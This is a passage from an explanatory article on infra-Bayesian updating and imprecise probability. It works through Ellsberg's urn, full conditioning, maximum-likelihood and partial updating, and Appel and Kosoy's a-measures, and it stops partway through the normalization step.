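# Infra-Bayesian updating and dynamic consistency under Knightian uncertainty

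## Sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and plans

Infra-Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence. The agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, with no weights for how likely each one is, and the agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. If such an agent applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, it may then prefer a different action from the one its earlier plan prescribed for that evidence. An ordinary Bayesian never faces this conflict. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids it by carrying forward the value the plan would have earned had the evidence been different.

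Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy published the framework in August 2020 in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy about the work on a podcast. Appel and Kosoy began with the problem of a learner whose hypotheses cannot include the true environment, because the environment is more complex than the learner and may even contain it. Such a learner can still know some property of its environment, for instance that every other bit in a sequence is 0, and can treat the set of all distributions with that property as a single hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy wanted a way to update such sets that stays consistent with plans made earlier, but they could not find a good one for plain sets of environments. They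 now regard the notation in the posts as obsolete, and a note at the top refers newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which works with sets of ordinary probability distributions and introduces the more general objects only in its fifth part.

### Credal sets and the worst case

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. Knightian uncertainty, in the sense used here, is uncertainty for which the agent has no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates it with Daniel Ellsberg's urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and the description gives no reason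 to favour one value over another.

Each possible composition of the urn gives one probability distribution, with probability 1/3 for red, b for blue, and 2/3 − b for yellow. There are sixty-one compositions, from no blue marbles to sixty. A credal set is a set of distributions that is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it contains its limit points. The urn's credal set therefore also includes the distributions between these sixty-one. Neither condition changes any decision for an agent who looks only at the worst case. A bet's expected value under a mixture lies between its expected values under the components, so adding mixtures never lowers the minimum, and closedness ensures that some member of the set attains that minimum.

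The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. For blue these are 0 and 2/3. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its complement, so the lower probabilities of all events determine the upper probabilities, and vice versa.

The same idea extends from events to payoffs. An event is a set of possible states of the world, and a payoff function f assigns a number to every state (statisticians say "gamble", economists "act"). The numbers stand for utility, so the agent has no further dislike of risk to account for. Write p(f) for the expected value of f under the distribution p. The worst-case expected value of f, also called its lower expectation, is then

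E(f) = the minimum of p(f) over all p in the credal set.

Maximin choice means taking the option whose worst-case expected value is highest. Four bets on the urn, each paying 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, show how it works:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
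| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A maximin agent prefers bet I to bet II, and bet IV to bet III, as do many people in experiments. No single distribution can account for both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The agent also trades oddly, refusing both to buy and to sell bet II at any price strictly between 0 and 2/3. At a price of 0.3, for example, buying has a worst-case value of −0.3, and selling has a worst-case value of 0.3 − 2/3, or about −0.37.

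The agent assumes the worst about which distribution is true, but not about chance outcomes under a given distribution. It values bet I at 1/3 even though the marble may well not be red. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, repeat the complaint that maximin is too conservative and compare it with more permissive criteria. Maximality keeps every option that no other option beats under all the distributions at once, and E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution. Both can leave several options, whereas maximin usually picks one, however wide the set of distributions is. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, think the charge of pessimism is partly unfair, because the worst-case optimum is often what a Bayesian with a suitably noncommittal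 prior would choose. Appel and Kosoy value the criterion because it guarantees that the agent's expected payoff is at least the worst-case value if the true distribution is in the set. The agent will do better than that wherever no adversary is at work.

### Deciding in advance and deciding later

A decision tree lays out a problem in time. At its decision nodes the agent picks a branch, at its chance nodes an event settles which branch follows, and every path ends in a payoff. Huntley and Troffaes use the case of a walker in the Lake District who may take a waterproof or leave it at home. With the waterproof the day is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather; without it, 5 and 20. A newspaper forecast predicts rain with probability 0.6. Rain follows a rain forecast with probability 0.7 and a dry forecast with probability 0.2. (In the original the newspaper costs money. Here it is free.)

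A policy, or plan, is a rule fixed in advance for what to do after each possible observation. The walker has four policies, because there are two forecasts and two possible actions after each. Each policy determines the walker's payoff in every state, so it corresponds to a payoff function.

The walker can choose in two ways. The first is to compare whole policies before seeing the forecast. Taking the waterproof only when the forecast predicts rain has the highest expected value, 13.7. Always taking it and never taking it each have an expected value of 12.5, and taking it only on a dry forecast has one of 11.3. The second way is to read the forecast, update by Bayes' rule and then decide. After a rain forecast, taking the waterproof is worth 11.5 and going without is worth 9.5. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 14 and going without is worth 17. Under both methods, the walker takes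 the waterproof only when the forecast predicts rain.

In a tree with several stages, the second method uses backward induction, starting from the last decisions and working back to the first. This takes much less work than comparing whole policies in advance. With ten possible forecasts and two actions, there are 1,024 policies to compare, but backward induction needs only ten choices between two actions, one for each forecast.

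For a single distribution the agreement is no accident. Take an event A with positive probability, and two policies that differ only in what they prescribe after A. Let f and g be their payoff functions. The expected value of f splits into a part inside the event and a part outside it:

p(f) = p(A) × p(f | A) + (the sum of p(s) × f(s) over all states s outside A).

Here p(f | A) is the expected value of f after Bayes' rule. The expected value of g splits in the same way. Outside A the two policies pay the same, so the second part is the same number for both, and subtraction removes it:

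p(f) − p(g) = p(A) × [p(f | A) − p(g | A)].

Since p(A) is positive, the policy that looks better beforehand is the one whose continuation looks better afterwards. In the walker's case, let A be a rain forecast, and compare following the forecast with never taking the waterproof. The inside part is 0.6 × 11.5 = 6.9 for following the forecast and 0.6 × 9.5 = 5.7 for never taking the waterproof. The outside part is 0.4 × 17 = 6.8 for both policies, so an agent that has just read a rain forecast can ignore it.

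The argument assumes that payoffs outside A do not depend on what the policy prescribes inside A. This fails if, for example, someone predicts how the agent would act after A and bases the agent's payoff on that prediction when A does not happen.

A minimum over a set of distributions does not split in this way. The outside part is the same for both policies under any one distribution, but it varies between distributions, so it helps determine which one is worst. In general, lower expectations satisfy only the inequality E(f) + E(g) ≤ E(f + g), which Huntley and Troffaes list among their basic properties. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0, but together they are worth 2/3 whatever the urn's composition.

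Let A be the event that the marble is not yellow. When A occurs, bet III pays the same as bet I, and bet IV pays the same as bet II. When the marble is yellow, bets I and II pay 0, while bets III and IV pay 1. Adding the same payoff to both bets in a pair cannot change an expected-value maximiser's ranking, but it reverses the maximin agent's, from red over blue to blue over red. Bet II does worst under the composition with no blue marbles. That composition does not lower bet IV's expected value, because bet IV also pays on yellow and every missing blue marble is a yellow one.

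Backward induction depends on being able to ignore the outside part, and Huntley and Troffaes show that it can fail to find the maximin policy. It does work for maximality and E-admissibility, but under those criteria the agent may have to carry a set of surviving plans back through the tree.

### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

The single-distribution agent automatically meets two requirements. To state them, let f and g be payoff functions and let A be an event that the agent does not treat as impossible.

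*Dynamic consistency* means that if f and g agree outside A, the agent weakly prefers f to g after observing A if and only if it weakly preferred f to g beforehand.

*Consequentialism*: if f and g agree inside A, then the agent is indifferent between them after observing A.

The first requires the ranking of continuations to match the earlier ranking of the whole plans that contain them. The second requires choice after an event to ignore what would have happened if the event had not occurred. According to the economist Spyros Galanis, this means that past actions, forgone payoffs and events that did not occur must not influence present preferences.

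Definitions of dynamic consistency vary. Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, states only the direction from plan to later choice. Appel and Kosoy require the opposite direction, that if one continuation looks better after the update, then the policy containing it must have looked better from the start. The two-way version above covers both. Other authors compare only the best options rather than the whole ranking. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call a criterion dynamically consistent if the action that the best advance rule prescribes is still among the best after the data are observed. Grünwald and Halpern call a requirement of this kind time consistency, and find that in general neither it nor dynamic consistency implies the other.

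Lim and Park illustrate a breach of dynamic consistency with a regulator that publishes an approval rule for new drugs and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet every condition in the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points out an extreme form, in which an agent may prefer f to g today while knowing that it will prefer g to f tomorrow, whether or not the event occurs.

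Kovach credits Ghirardato (2002), *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, with showing that an agent with expected-utility preferences after every event satisfies the two requirements if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule.

A maximin agent cannot in general satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, as the urn shows. Suppose the agent learns that the marble is not yellow. Bets I and II pay the same if the marble is yellow, and the agent preferred bet I beforehand, so dynamic consistency requires it to prefer bet I now. Bets III and IV also pay the same if the marble is yellow, and the agent preferred bet IV beforehand, so it must prefer bet IV now. But with yellow ruled out, consequentialism makes it indifferent between bets I and III, and between bets II and IV. It would therefore have to prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also the reverse. No update rule can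 avoid this contradiction, because it follows from the two requirements and the agent's preferences before the evidence.

One of them has to be given up. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, had already kept dynamic consistency for agents of this kind by applying Bayes' rule to a subset of the distributions that depends in part on the agent's preferences. Appel and Kosoy also keep it, but by attaching to each distribution a record of the plan's payoff outside the event. In Ellsberg's urn, that record would hold the payoff on yellow, which is the only difference between the first pair of bets and the second. The standard practice with sets of probabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to condition every distribution in the set on what the agent has learned, which is simpler and keeps no such record.

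## Conditioning every probability in the set

Conditioning every distribution in the credal set is called full conditioning. When an agent holds a credal set C and observes an event A to which every distribution in C gives positive probability, the procedure has three steps.

1. For each distribution p in C, set the probability of every state outside A to 0.
2. Divide the probabilities of the remaining states by p(A), so that they add up to 1 again. This gives the conditional distribution.
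3. Collect the conditional distributions into a new set, and value each payoff function f by its worst case over that set:

E(f | A) = the minimum of p(f | A) over all p in C.

In Ellsberg's urn, let b again be the probability of blue, and let A be the event that the marble is not yellow, which has probability 1/3 + b. Given A, the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is 1 if the urn has no blue marbles and 1/3 if it has sixty. The probability of blue given A therefore lies between 0 and 2/3.

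The new set is also a credal set. Conditioning a mixture of two distributions on A gives a mixture of their conditional distributions, in which the distribution that gave A the higher probability has more weight than before. The agent therefore needs to condition only the extreme members of the set. In the urn, these are the composition with no blue marbles and the composition with no yellow ones.

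Statisticians use the procedure when they cannot accurately specify a prior, the distribution they hold before seeing the data. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes how they take a set of priors, update each one, and report the range of answers.

The statistician Peter Walley arrived at the same operation from betting. His generalized Bayes rule, as set out by de Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, treats a lower expectation as the highest price at which the agent is willing to buy a payoff. Suppose the agent buys f at a price μ, on the understanding that the purchase is cancelled if A fails. It then receives f − μ inside A and 0 outside. The generalized Bayes rule sets μ so that this deal has a worst-case value of exactly 0:

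E(1_A × (f − μ)) = 0,

where 1_A equals 1 inside A and 0 outside. Under a distribution p, the deal is worth p(A) × [p(f | A) − μ]. The smallest of these values is 0 only if no bracket is negative and at least one is 0, so μ must be the smallest value of p(f | A). That is the number full conditioning gives.

Economists call the operation full Bayesian updating. Several authors had proposed it before *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derived it from assumptions about preferences.

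### When some distributions gave the evidence no chance

Bayes' rule divides by p(A), so it is undefined for a distribution that gives A probability zero. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and the agent has no probabilities for which it is. The first toss lands tails. What is the value of a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads?

Walley's equation no longer settles the matter. Under the two-headed coin, the cancellable deal is worth 0 at any price, because tails never comes up. Under the fair coin it is worth 1/2 × (1/2 − μ). The worst case is therefore 0 for every price up to 1/2. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe two ways to choose among these solutions:

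- *Natural extension* takes the most cautious one. If any distribution in the set gives A probability 0, the agent values f at its lowest payoff anywhere in A. The bet on heads is worth 0.
- *Regular extension* takes the highest one. This amounts to dropping the distributions that gave A probability 0 and conditioning the others. The bet on heads is worth 1/2. If every distribution gave A probability 0, regular extension also falls back on the lowest payoff in A.

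*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) calls beliefs under natural extension "completely uninformative" in such cases and points out that people often need informative ones. For example, a normally distributed quantity takes any exact value with probability 0, but we can often learn a good deal about a related quantity from its value. According to *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017), a distribution that gave probability 0 to something that has just happened must be at least partly wrong, which is a reason to drop it.

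Economists mostly avoid the problem or follow regular extension. Hanany and Klibanoff consider only events to which every distribution gives positive probability. When Pires forms the conditioned set, she leaves out the distributions that give A probability 0, but her main result also requires every distribution to give A positive probability.

### Pires's coherence condition

Pires starts from an agent that has a preference ordering before the evidence and another after each possible event. In every case the agent maximises worst-case expected utility, with the same utility function throughout. It also satisfies consequentialism. These assumptions allow the agent to hold any credal set at all on A, however unrelated to its original one. A single coherence condition links the two:

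If an agent is indifferent between f and a sure payoff y after learning that A occurred, then beforehand it is indifferent between y and a plan that pays f if A occurs and y otherwise.

Pires proves that when every distribution gives A positive probability, such an agent satisfies the condition if and only if its credal set after A is the one that full conditioning produces.

The condition turns out to be Walley's equation in another form. Under a distribution p, the plan that pays f inside A and y outside is worth

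y + p(A) × [p(f | A) − y].

The worst case of this expression is y exactly when y is the smallest value of p(f | A). Full conditioning therefore satisfies the condition, and nothing else does, because any two different credal sets give different worst-case values for at least one payoff function. An agent with some other set on A would attach the wrong y to that function and violate the condition. If some distributions give A probability 0, the proof shows only that the agent's new set must contain all the conditioned distributions, and it may contain others. Natural extension and regular extension both meet the condition in that case.

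In the urn example, a bet on red has a worst-case value of 1/3 once the agent knows that the marble is not yellow. The condition then requires a plan paying 1 on red, 0 on blue and 1/3 on yellow to have a worst-case value of 1/3 beforehand. The plan meets this requirement because its expected value ranges from 1/3 with sixty blue marbles to 5/9 with none.

Pires's condition is much weaker than dynamic consistency. It only compares an uncertain payoff with a sure one, with the payoff outside A fixed at that same sure amount. The bet on red is therefore paired with a payoff of 1/3 on yellow, while the bet on blue, which has a conditional worst-case value of 0, is paired with a payoff of 0 on yellow. Dynamic consistency concerns the comparison between red and blue when both plans pay the same on yellow, which Pires's condition does not cover.

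Full conditioning preserves any ranking that holds under every distribution in the set. Suppose f and g yield the same utility outside A, and f has the higher expected value under every distribution. The argument for a single distribution then applies to each member of the set, so f also has the higher conditional expected value under every one. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) credits Ghirardato and colleagues (2008) with showing that full conditioning is equivalent to dynamic consistency for these unanimous rankings. A maximin agent can be dynamically inconsistent when the distributions rank f and g differently.

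### How well each distribution predicted the evidence

Dividing by p(A) removes any record of how large p(A) was. For example, an agent whose set has two extreme members, p and q, observes an event A that had probability 0.5 under p and 0.01 under q. It can now accept a safe payoff of 0.2 or take a gamble with an expected value of 0.9 under p and 0.1 under q. If A had not occurred, the agent would have received 0.5 whatever it planned to do after A.

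| Option | Value under p | Value under q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to gamble after A | 0.70 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Plan to play safe after A | 0.35 | 0.497 | 0.35 |
| Gamble, valued after A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Play safe, valued after A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before observing A, the agent plans to gamble. After A, full conditioning makes it play safe, which lowers the worst-case value of its whole policy from 0.496 to 0.35. Planning to gamble raises the policy's value by 0.35 under p and lowers it by only 0.001 under q, because A rarely happens under q. Full conditioning multiplies the gain by 2 and the loss by 100, and q then determines the choice. The same would happen if A had a probability of one in a million under q, but if that probability were exactly 0, regular extension would remove q and the agent would gamble.

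For comparison, a Bayesian who began with equal weights on p and q would now give q a weight of 1/51 and value the gamble at about 0.88.

Appel and Kosoy split updating into two steps partly for this reason. The agent first restricts each distribution to the observed event, which leaves totals of 0.5 and 0.01 in this example, and then rescales. Full conditioning rescales each distribution by its own total, which removes the difference between the totals.

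Pires concedes that full conditioning can look extreme, since the agent keeps using distributions that gave the evidence very little probability. She still thinks it the most appropriate rule for a maximin agent, which is likely to be conservative and would reject a distribution only if it was sure that it could not be the true one. The example above somewhat weakens this defence, because the agent that planned to gamble was just as conservative. It guarded against the possibility of q, and the gamble still had the better worst case.

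An agent using full conditioning can still learn from evidence, because each distribution can contain several hypotheses and Bayes' rule shifts probability between them. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the agent's probabilities for the 0.9 hypothesis range from 0.01 to 0.99. After five heads in a row, the lowest of these probabilities rises to about 0.998. But if the range starts as the whole interval from 0 to 1, it stays that way after any number of heads. A distribution that starts at 0 remains there, and full conditioning never discards it for predicting badly. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, prove a general result of this kind, that without prior information the generalized Bayes rule cannot update at all, however strong the data.

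### Keeping only the best predictors

Maximum-likelihood updating goes to the other extreme. The agent finds the highest probability that any distribution in the set gave to A, keeps only the distributions that gave A that probability, and conditions those:

E(f | A) = the minimum of p(f | A) over the p in C for which p(A) is largest.

In the example with p and q, the agent keeps only p, values the gamble at 0.9 and follows its plan. Pires reports that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1993) derived the rule by supposing that the agent would have received the best possible prize if A had not occurred. For a class of credal sets that includes the urn's, the rule coincides with Dempster's rule of conditioning, from the theory of belief functions. In Gong and Meng's formulation, Dempster's rule calculates the upper probability of B given A by dividing the highest probability of "B and A" by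 the highest probability of A.

Kovach finds both extremes unsatisfactory and gives the example of an investor who asks three forecasters whether the economy will grow. The forecasters put the probability that it will not grow at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12. The investor then learns that the economy is not growing. Under full conditioning, she trusts the first forecaster as much as the third. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she listens only to the third, although the second's forecast was nearly as good.

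Discarding distributions can also make the agent's beliefs depend on the order in which news arrives. Let B be an event inside A. Suppose p gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, while q gives them 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that learns A first keeps p and drops q, so it has only p left when it learns B. An agent that learns B directly keeps q. Both agents end up with the same information, but the first has lost q, which gave B seven times the probability that p did. Kovach shows that full conditioning never has this problem, because conditioning on A and then on B gives the same distribution as conditioning on B directly.

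Kovach's own proposal, partial Bayesian updating, uses a threshold between 0 and 1, which may differ from event to event. The agent keeps every distribution whose probability for A is at least that fraction of the highest one, and conditions those on A. A threshold of 0 gives full conditioning, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. Intermediate thresholds can lead to choices that neither extreme would. In one of Kovach's examples, an agent is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on blue at both extremes, since each bet is worth 2.5 under full conditioning and 5 under maximum-likelihood updating. At a threshold of one half, red is worth 3 and blue 2.5. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) applies the same test in machine learning, discarding any model whose likelihood is less than a chosen fraction of the best model's. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence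 in Beliefs*, develops a more general rule, under which the agent gives up the conditional beliefs it has least confidence in. Full conditioning and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of this rule too.

### The urn in two stages

A threshold lets the agent take some account of how well each distribution predicted the evidence. Whether that is enough to protect its plans can be checked on Ellsberg's urn, which Hanany and Klibanoff turn into a problem with two stages. (They use an urn with 120 balls and a narrower set of distributions. The figures here are for the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow.)

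Someone draws a marble and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is not, the agent bets on red or blue, and a winning bet pays 1. If it is yellow, the agent makes no bet and receives a fixed payoff, which is 0 in one version of the problem and 1 in the other. The agent is in effect choosing between bets I and II in the first version, and between bets III and IV in the second.

| | Worst-case value of red | Worst-case value of blue | Choice |
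|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made beforehand, yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 0 | red |
| Plan made beforehand, yellow pays 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | blue |
| After "not yellow", full conditioning | 1/3 | 0 | red |
| After "not yellow", maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 2/3 | blue |

When yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on blue, which guarantees an expected value of 2/3. It then learns that the marble is not yellow. Under full conditioning, the worst case for blue is the urn with no blue marbles, so blue is worth 0 and the agent switches to red. Before the update, that urn did not lower the plan's value, because its yellow marbles would have paid instead. After conditioning on "not yellow", the agent's beliefs no longer reflect those winnings. The agent therefore ends up carrying out bet III, which has a worst-case value of 1/3. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have paid up to 1/3 beforehand to commit to blue.

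When yellow pays 0, the agent follows its plan under full conditioning but not under maximum-likelihood updating. The plan is to bet on red, which has a worst-case value of 1/3. Under maximum-likelihood updating, an agent that learns "not yellow" keeps only the urn with no yellow marbles, because the news had probability 1 in that urn and a lower probability in every other. That urn has thirty red marbles and sixty blue, so the agent switches to blue. But the actual urn might contain no blue marbles, which is why the agent had planned to avoid blue, and its policy as a whole now has a worst-case value of 0.

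In experiments, people who are averse to ambiguity, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones, often break their plans. Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, ran a two-stage version of the three-colour urn and found that more subjects satisfied consequentialism than dynamic consistency. The difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism*, around a third of the subjects were ambiguity-averse, and most of these satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency.

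An intermediate threshold only changes which plan fails. Red is worth 1/3 after the news at any threshold, because the urn with no yellow marbles always passes the test. The value of blue rises with the threshold, because urns with few blue marbles start to fail the test. Below a threshold of one half, the agent bets on red in both versions of the problem, and above one half it bets on blue in both. At one half it is indifferent, so it could follow either plan without going against its new preferences.

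Hanany and Klibanoff notice a similar loophole in their own urn, where an agent that ends up treating the two colours as equally likely could keep both plans. They close it by adding a third option, which also works here. The third option is a hedge that pays 0.6 if the marble is red or blue and leaves the payoff on yellow unchanged. Before the news, the hedge has a worst-case value of 0.2 if yellow pays 0 and 0.6 if yellow pays 1, so the best plans are still red, at 1/3, and blue, at 2/3. After the news, the hedge is worth 0.6 for certain. To stay with red when yellow pays 0, the agent must give red a probability of at least 0.6 under every distribution it still holds, and to stay with blue when yellow pays 1, it must do the same for blue. No distribution gives both colours a probability of at least 0.6, so no single set of distributions over red and blue can support both plans. Full conditioning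 and maximum-likelihood updating each produce one set from the original beliefs and the news, whatever yellow pays, so under either rule the agent must abandon at least one of the plans.

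## The infra-Bayesian update step by step

The agent can keep both of its plans for the urn only if its updated belief contains something besides distributions. Appel and Kosoy show what else the belief needs with a smaller problem, in which every distribution gives the evidence the same probability.

### One coin and two environments

The agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". Its reward depends on which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it earns 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 if not. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

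To write this with a credal set, let each state record both the coin's result and the environment, which gives four states. COPY is then the distribution that gives probability 1/2 to each of its own two states, and REVERSE HEADS does the same with the other two. The credal set contains both distributions and all their mixtures, but mixtures never lower the minimum, so only the two environments need checking. The agent has four policies:

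| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The maximin policy is always to say "tails". On tails this is an easy choice, because saying "tails" earns 1 in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, but on heads the two environments reward opposite words.

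Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent applies full conditioning. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both words have a worst-case value of 0, so the agent is indifferent, although before the coin landed it strictly preferred the plan to say "tails". If it breaks the tie by saying "heads", the worst-case value of its whole policy falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Maximum-likelihood updating and any threshold between the two rules do no better, because both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so all these rules keep both environments.

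What the agent has lost is its record of the other branch. It had planned to say "tails" on tails. That part of the plan contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected value in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts to what it can still earn on heads, counted at the probability of 0.5 that heads had from the start, it gets:

| Word after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
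|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The policies "always say tails" and "match the coin" had these same values before the toss, so the agent says "tails", as planned. The agent guards against REVERSE HEADS because it would have earned less there if the coin had landed tails.

Suppose the agent had instead made a worse plan, to say "heads" on tails. The tails branch would then have contributed 0 in COPY and, as before, 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so this agent should say "heads". The two agents have the same credal set, have seen the coin land the same way and face the same rewards from here on, but they should say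 different words because they had different plans for a result that did not occur. This violates consequentialism, and it is how the rule can keep dynamic consistency.

An agent that could randomise in private would do better than any of the four policies. If it said "tails" after tails, and "heads" one time in four after heads, its expected value would be 0.625 in both environments. But Appel and Kosoy allow only deterministic policies. They treat a random number generator as part of the environment that the agent may consult, because a real one can be biased or insecure, and the agent may not have one.

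### A-measures and the raw update

The two tables suggest what an updated belief has to hold. For each environment, the agent needs the weight that remains on the observed branch and the value that the plan has secured on the others. Appel and Kosoy put the two together in an *a-measure*, short for affine measure. It is a pair (m, b), in which m is a measure and b is a number of at least 0. A measure gives each state a weight of at least 0, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The number b is the offset. An a-measure values a payoff function f at

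m(f) + b,

where m(f) is the sum of m(s) × f(s) over all states s. The name comes from this formula, since a linear function plus a constant is an affine function. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the same object as (λμ, b), with an ordinary probability distribution μ and a separate scale factor λ for its total weight.

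The agent's belief is now a set of a-measures (m, b), and the worst-case value of f is the smallest m(f) + b over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every measure m has total weight 1 and every offset b is 0. In the coin problem, the agent starts with the a-measures (COPY, 0) and (REVERSE HEADS, 0).

Let L be the function that equals 1 on the states in the observed event and 0 on all others. From here on, let g be the off-event payoff, the payoff function the agent assumes for states outside the event. In this example, g is what the agent's own plan would have earned there. The raw update replaces every a-measure in the set as follows:

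(m, b) → (m·L, b + m((1 − L)g)).

The right-hand side has three parts.

- m·L is the measure m cut down to the event. States inside the event keep their weights, and states outside it get weight 0. The agent does not divide by anything, so the total weight still shows how probable the event was.
- m((1 − L)g) is the value of the discarded states. It multiplies the old weight of each state outside the event by the payoff g gives there, and adds up the results.
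- b is the old offset, which holds value that earlier updates set aside. It is 0 at the first update.

When the coin lands heads, COPY loses its tails state, which had weight 0.5 and would have yielded 1. This leaves a weight of 0.5 on "heads, in COPY" and an offset of 0.5. REVERSE HEADS also loses a state of weight 0.5, leaving a weight of 0.5 on "heads, in REVERSE HEADS", but its offset is only 0.25 because the lost state would have yielded 0.5.

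The raw update preserves value in a precise sense. Let f be the payoff of some continuation inside the event. The updated a-measure gives it the value

m(Lf) + b + m((1 − L)g) = m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b.

The function Lf + (1 − L)g equals f inside the event and g outside it, so it is the payoff of the whole plan, and the right-hand side is the value the old a-measure assigned to that plan. This holds for every a-measure in the set, so it also holds for the smallest value. The agent therefore ranks continuations after the event in the same order as it ranked the plans containing them before. This conclusion requires g to be the payoff that those plans actually have outside the event.

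An agent that keeps the reduced weights must also keep the offsets, as the earlier example with p and q shows. There, p gave the event a probability of 0.5 and q gave it 0.01, and the agent would have received 0.5 if the event had not happened. The raw update turns p into a weight of 0.5 with an offset of 0.25, and q into a weight of 0.01 with an offset of 0.495.

| Option after the event | Value under p | Value under q | Worst case |
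|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, with offsets | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | 0.001 + 0.495 = 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Play safe, with offsets | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.002 + 0.495 = 0.497 | 0.35 |
| Gamble, weights only | 0.45 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Play safe, weights only | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The agent gambles as planned if it keeps the offsets, but plays safe if it drops them, because q then gives the worst case for both options. A small weight shrinks every payoff, so a minimum over the reduced measures alone tends to pick the distribution that gave the event the least probability. The offset corrects this by adding back the value from outside the event, which is most of the total value for a distribution that gave the event little probability.

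Aryal and colleagues point out that the raw update is linear. It turns a half-and-half mixture of two a-measures into the half-and-half mixture of their updated versions, whereas full conditioning changes the proportions. Because the raw update is linear, it creates no new extreme members, so an agent that starts with two environments needs to keep track of only two a-measures, however much it observes.

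### Shifting and rescaling

Payoffs here run from 0 to 1, and any bounded utility scale can be converted to this range. After the raw update in the coin problem, the worst-case value of the agent's policy can lie only between 0.25, if the policy earns 0 on heads in both environments, and 0.75, if it earns 1 on heads in both. Further observations would narrow the range again. Normalization rescales the values so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has a worst-case value of 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere has a worst-case value of 1. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets these two conditions.

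Write E(0) and E(1) for the worst-case values that the raw update gives to the constant payoffs 0 and 1. Normalization has two steps:

1. Subtract E(0) from every offset.
2. Divide every weight and every offset by E(1) − E(0).

In the coin problem, a payoff of 0 is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so E(0) is 0.25. A payoff of 1 is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so E(1) is 0.75.

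| | Weight, COPY | Offset, COPY | Weight, REVERSE HEADS | Offset, REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the raw update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After subtracting 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
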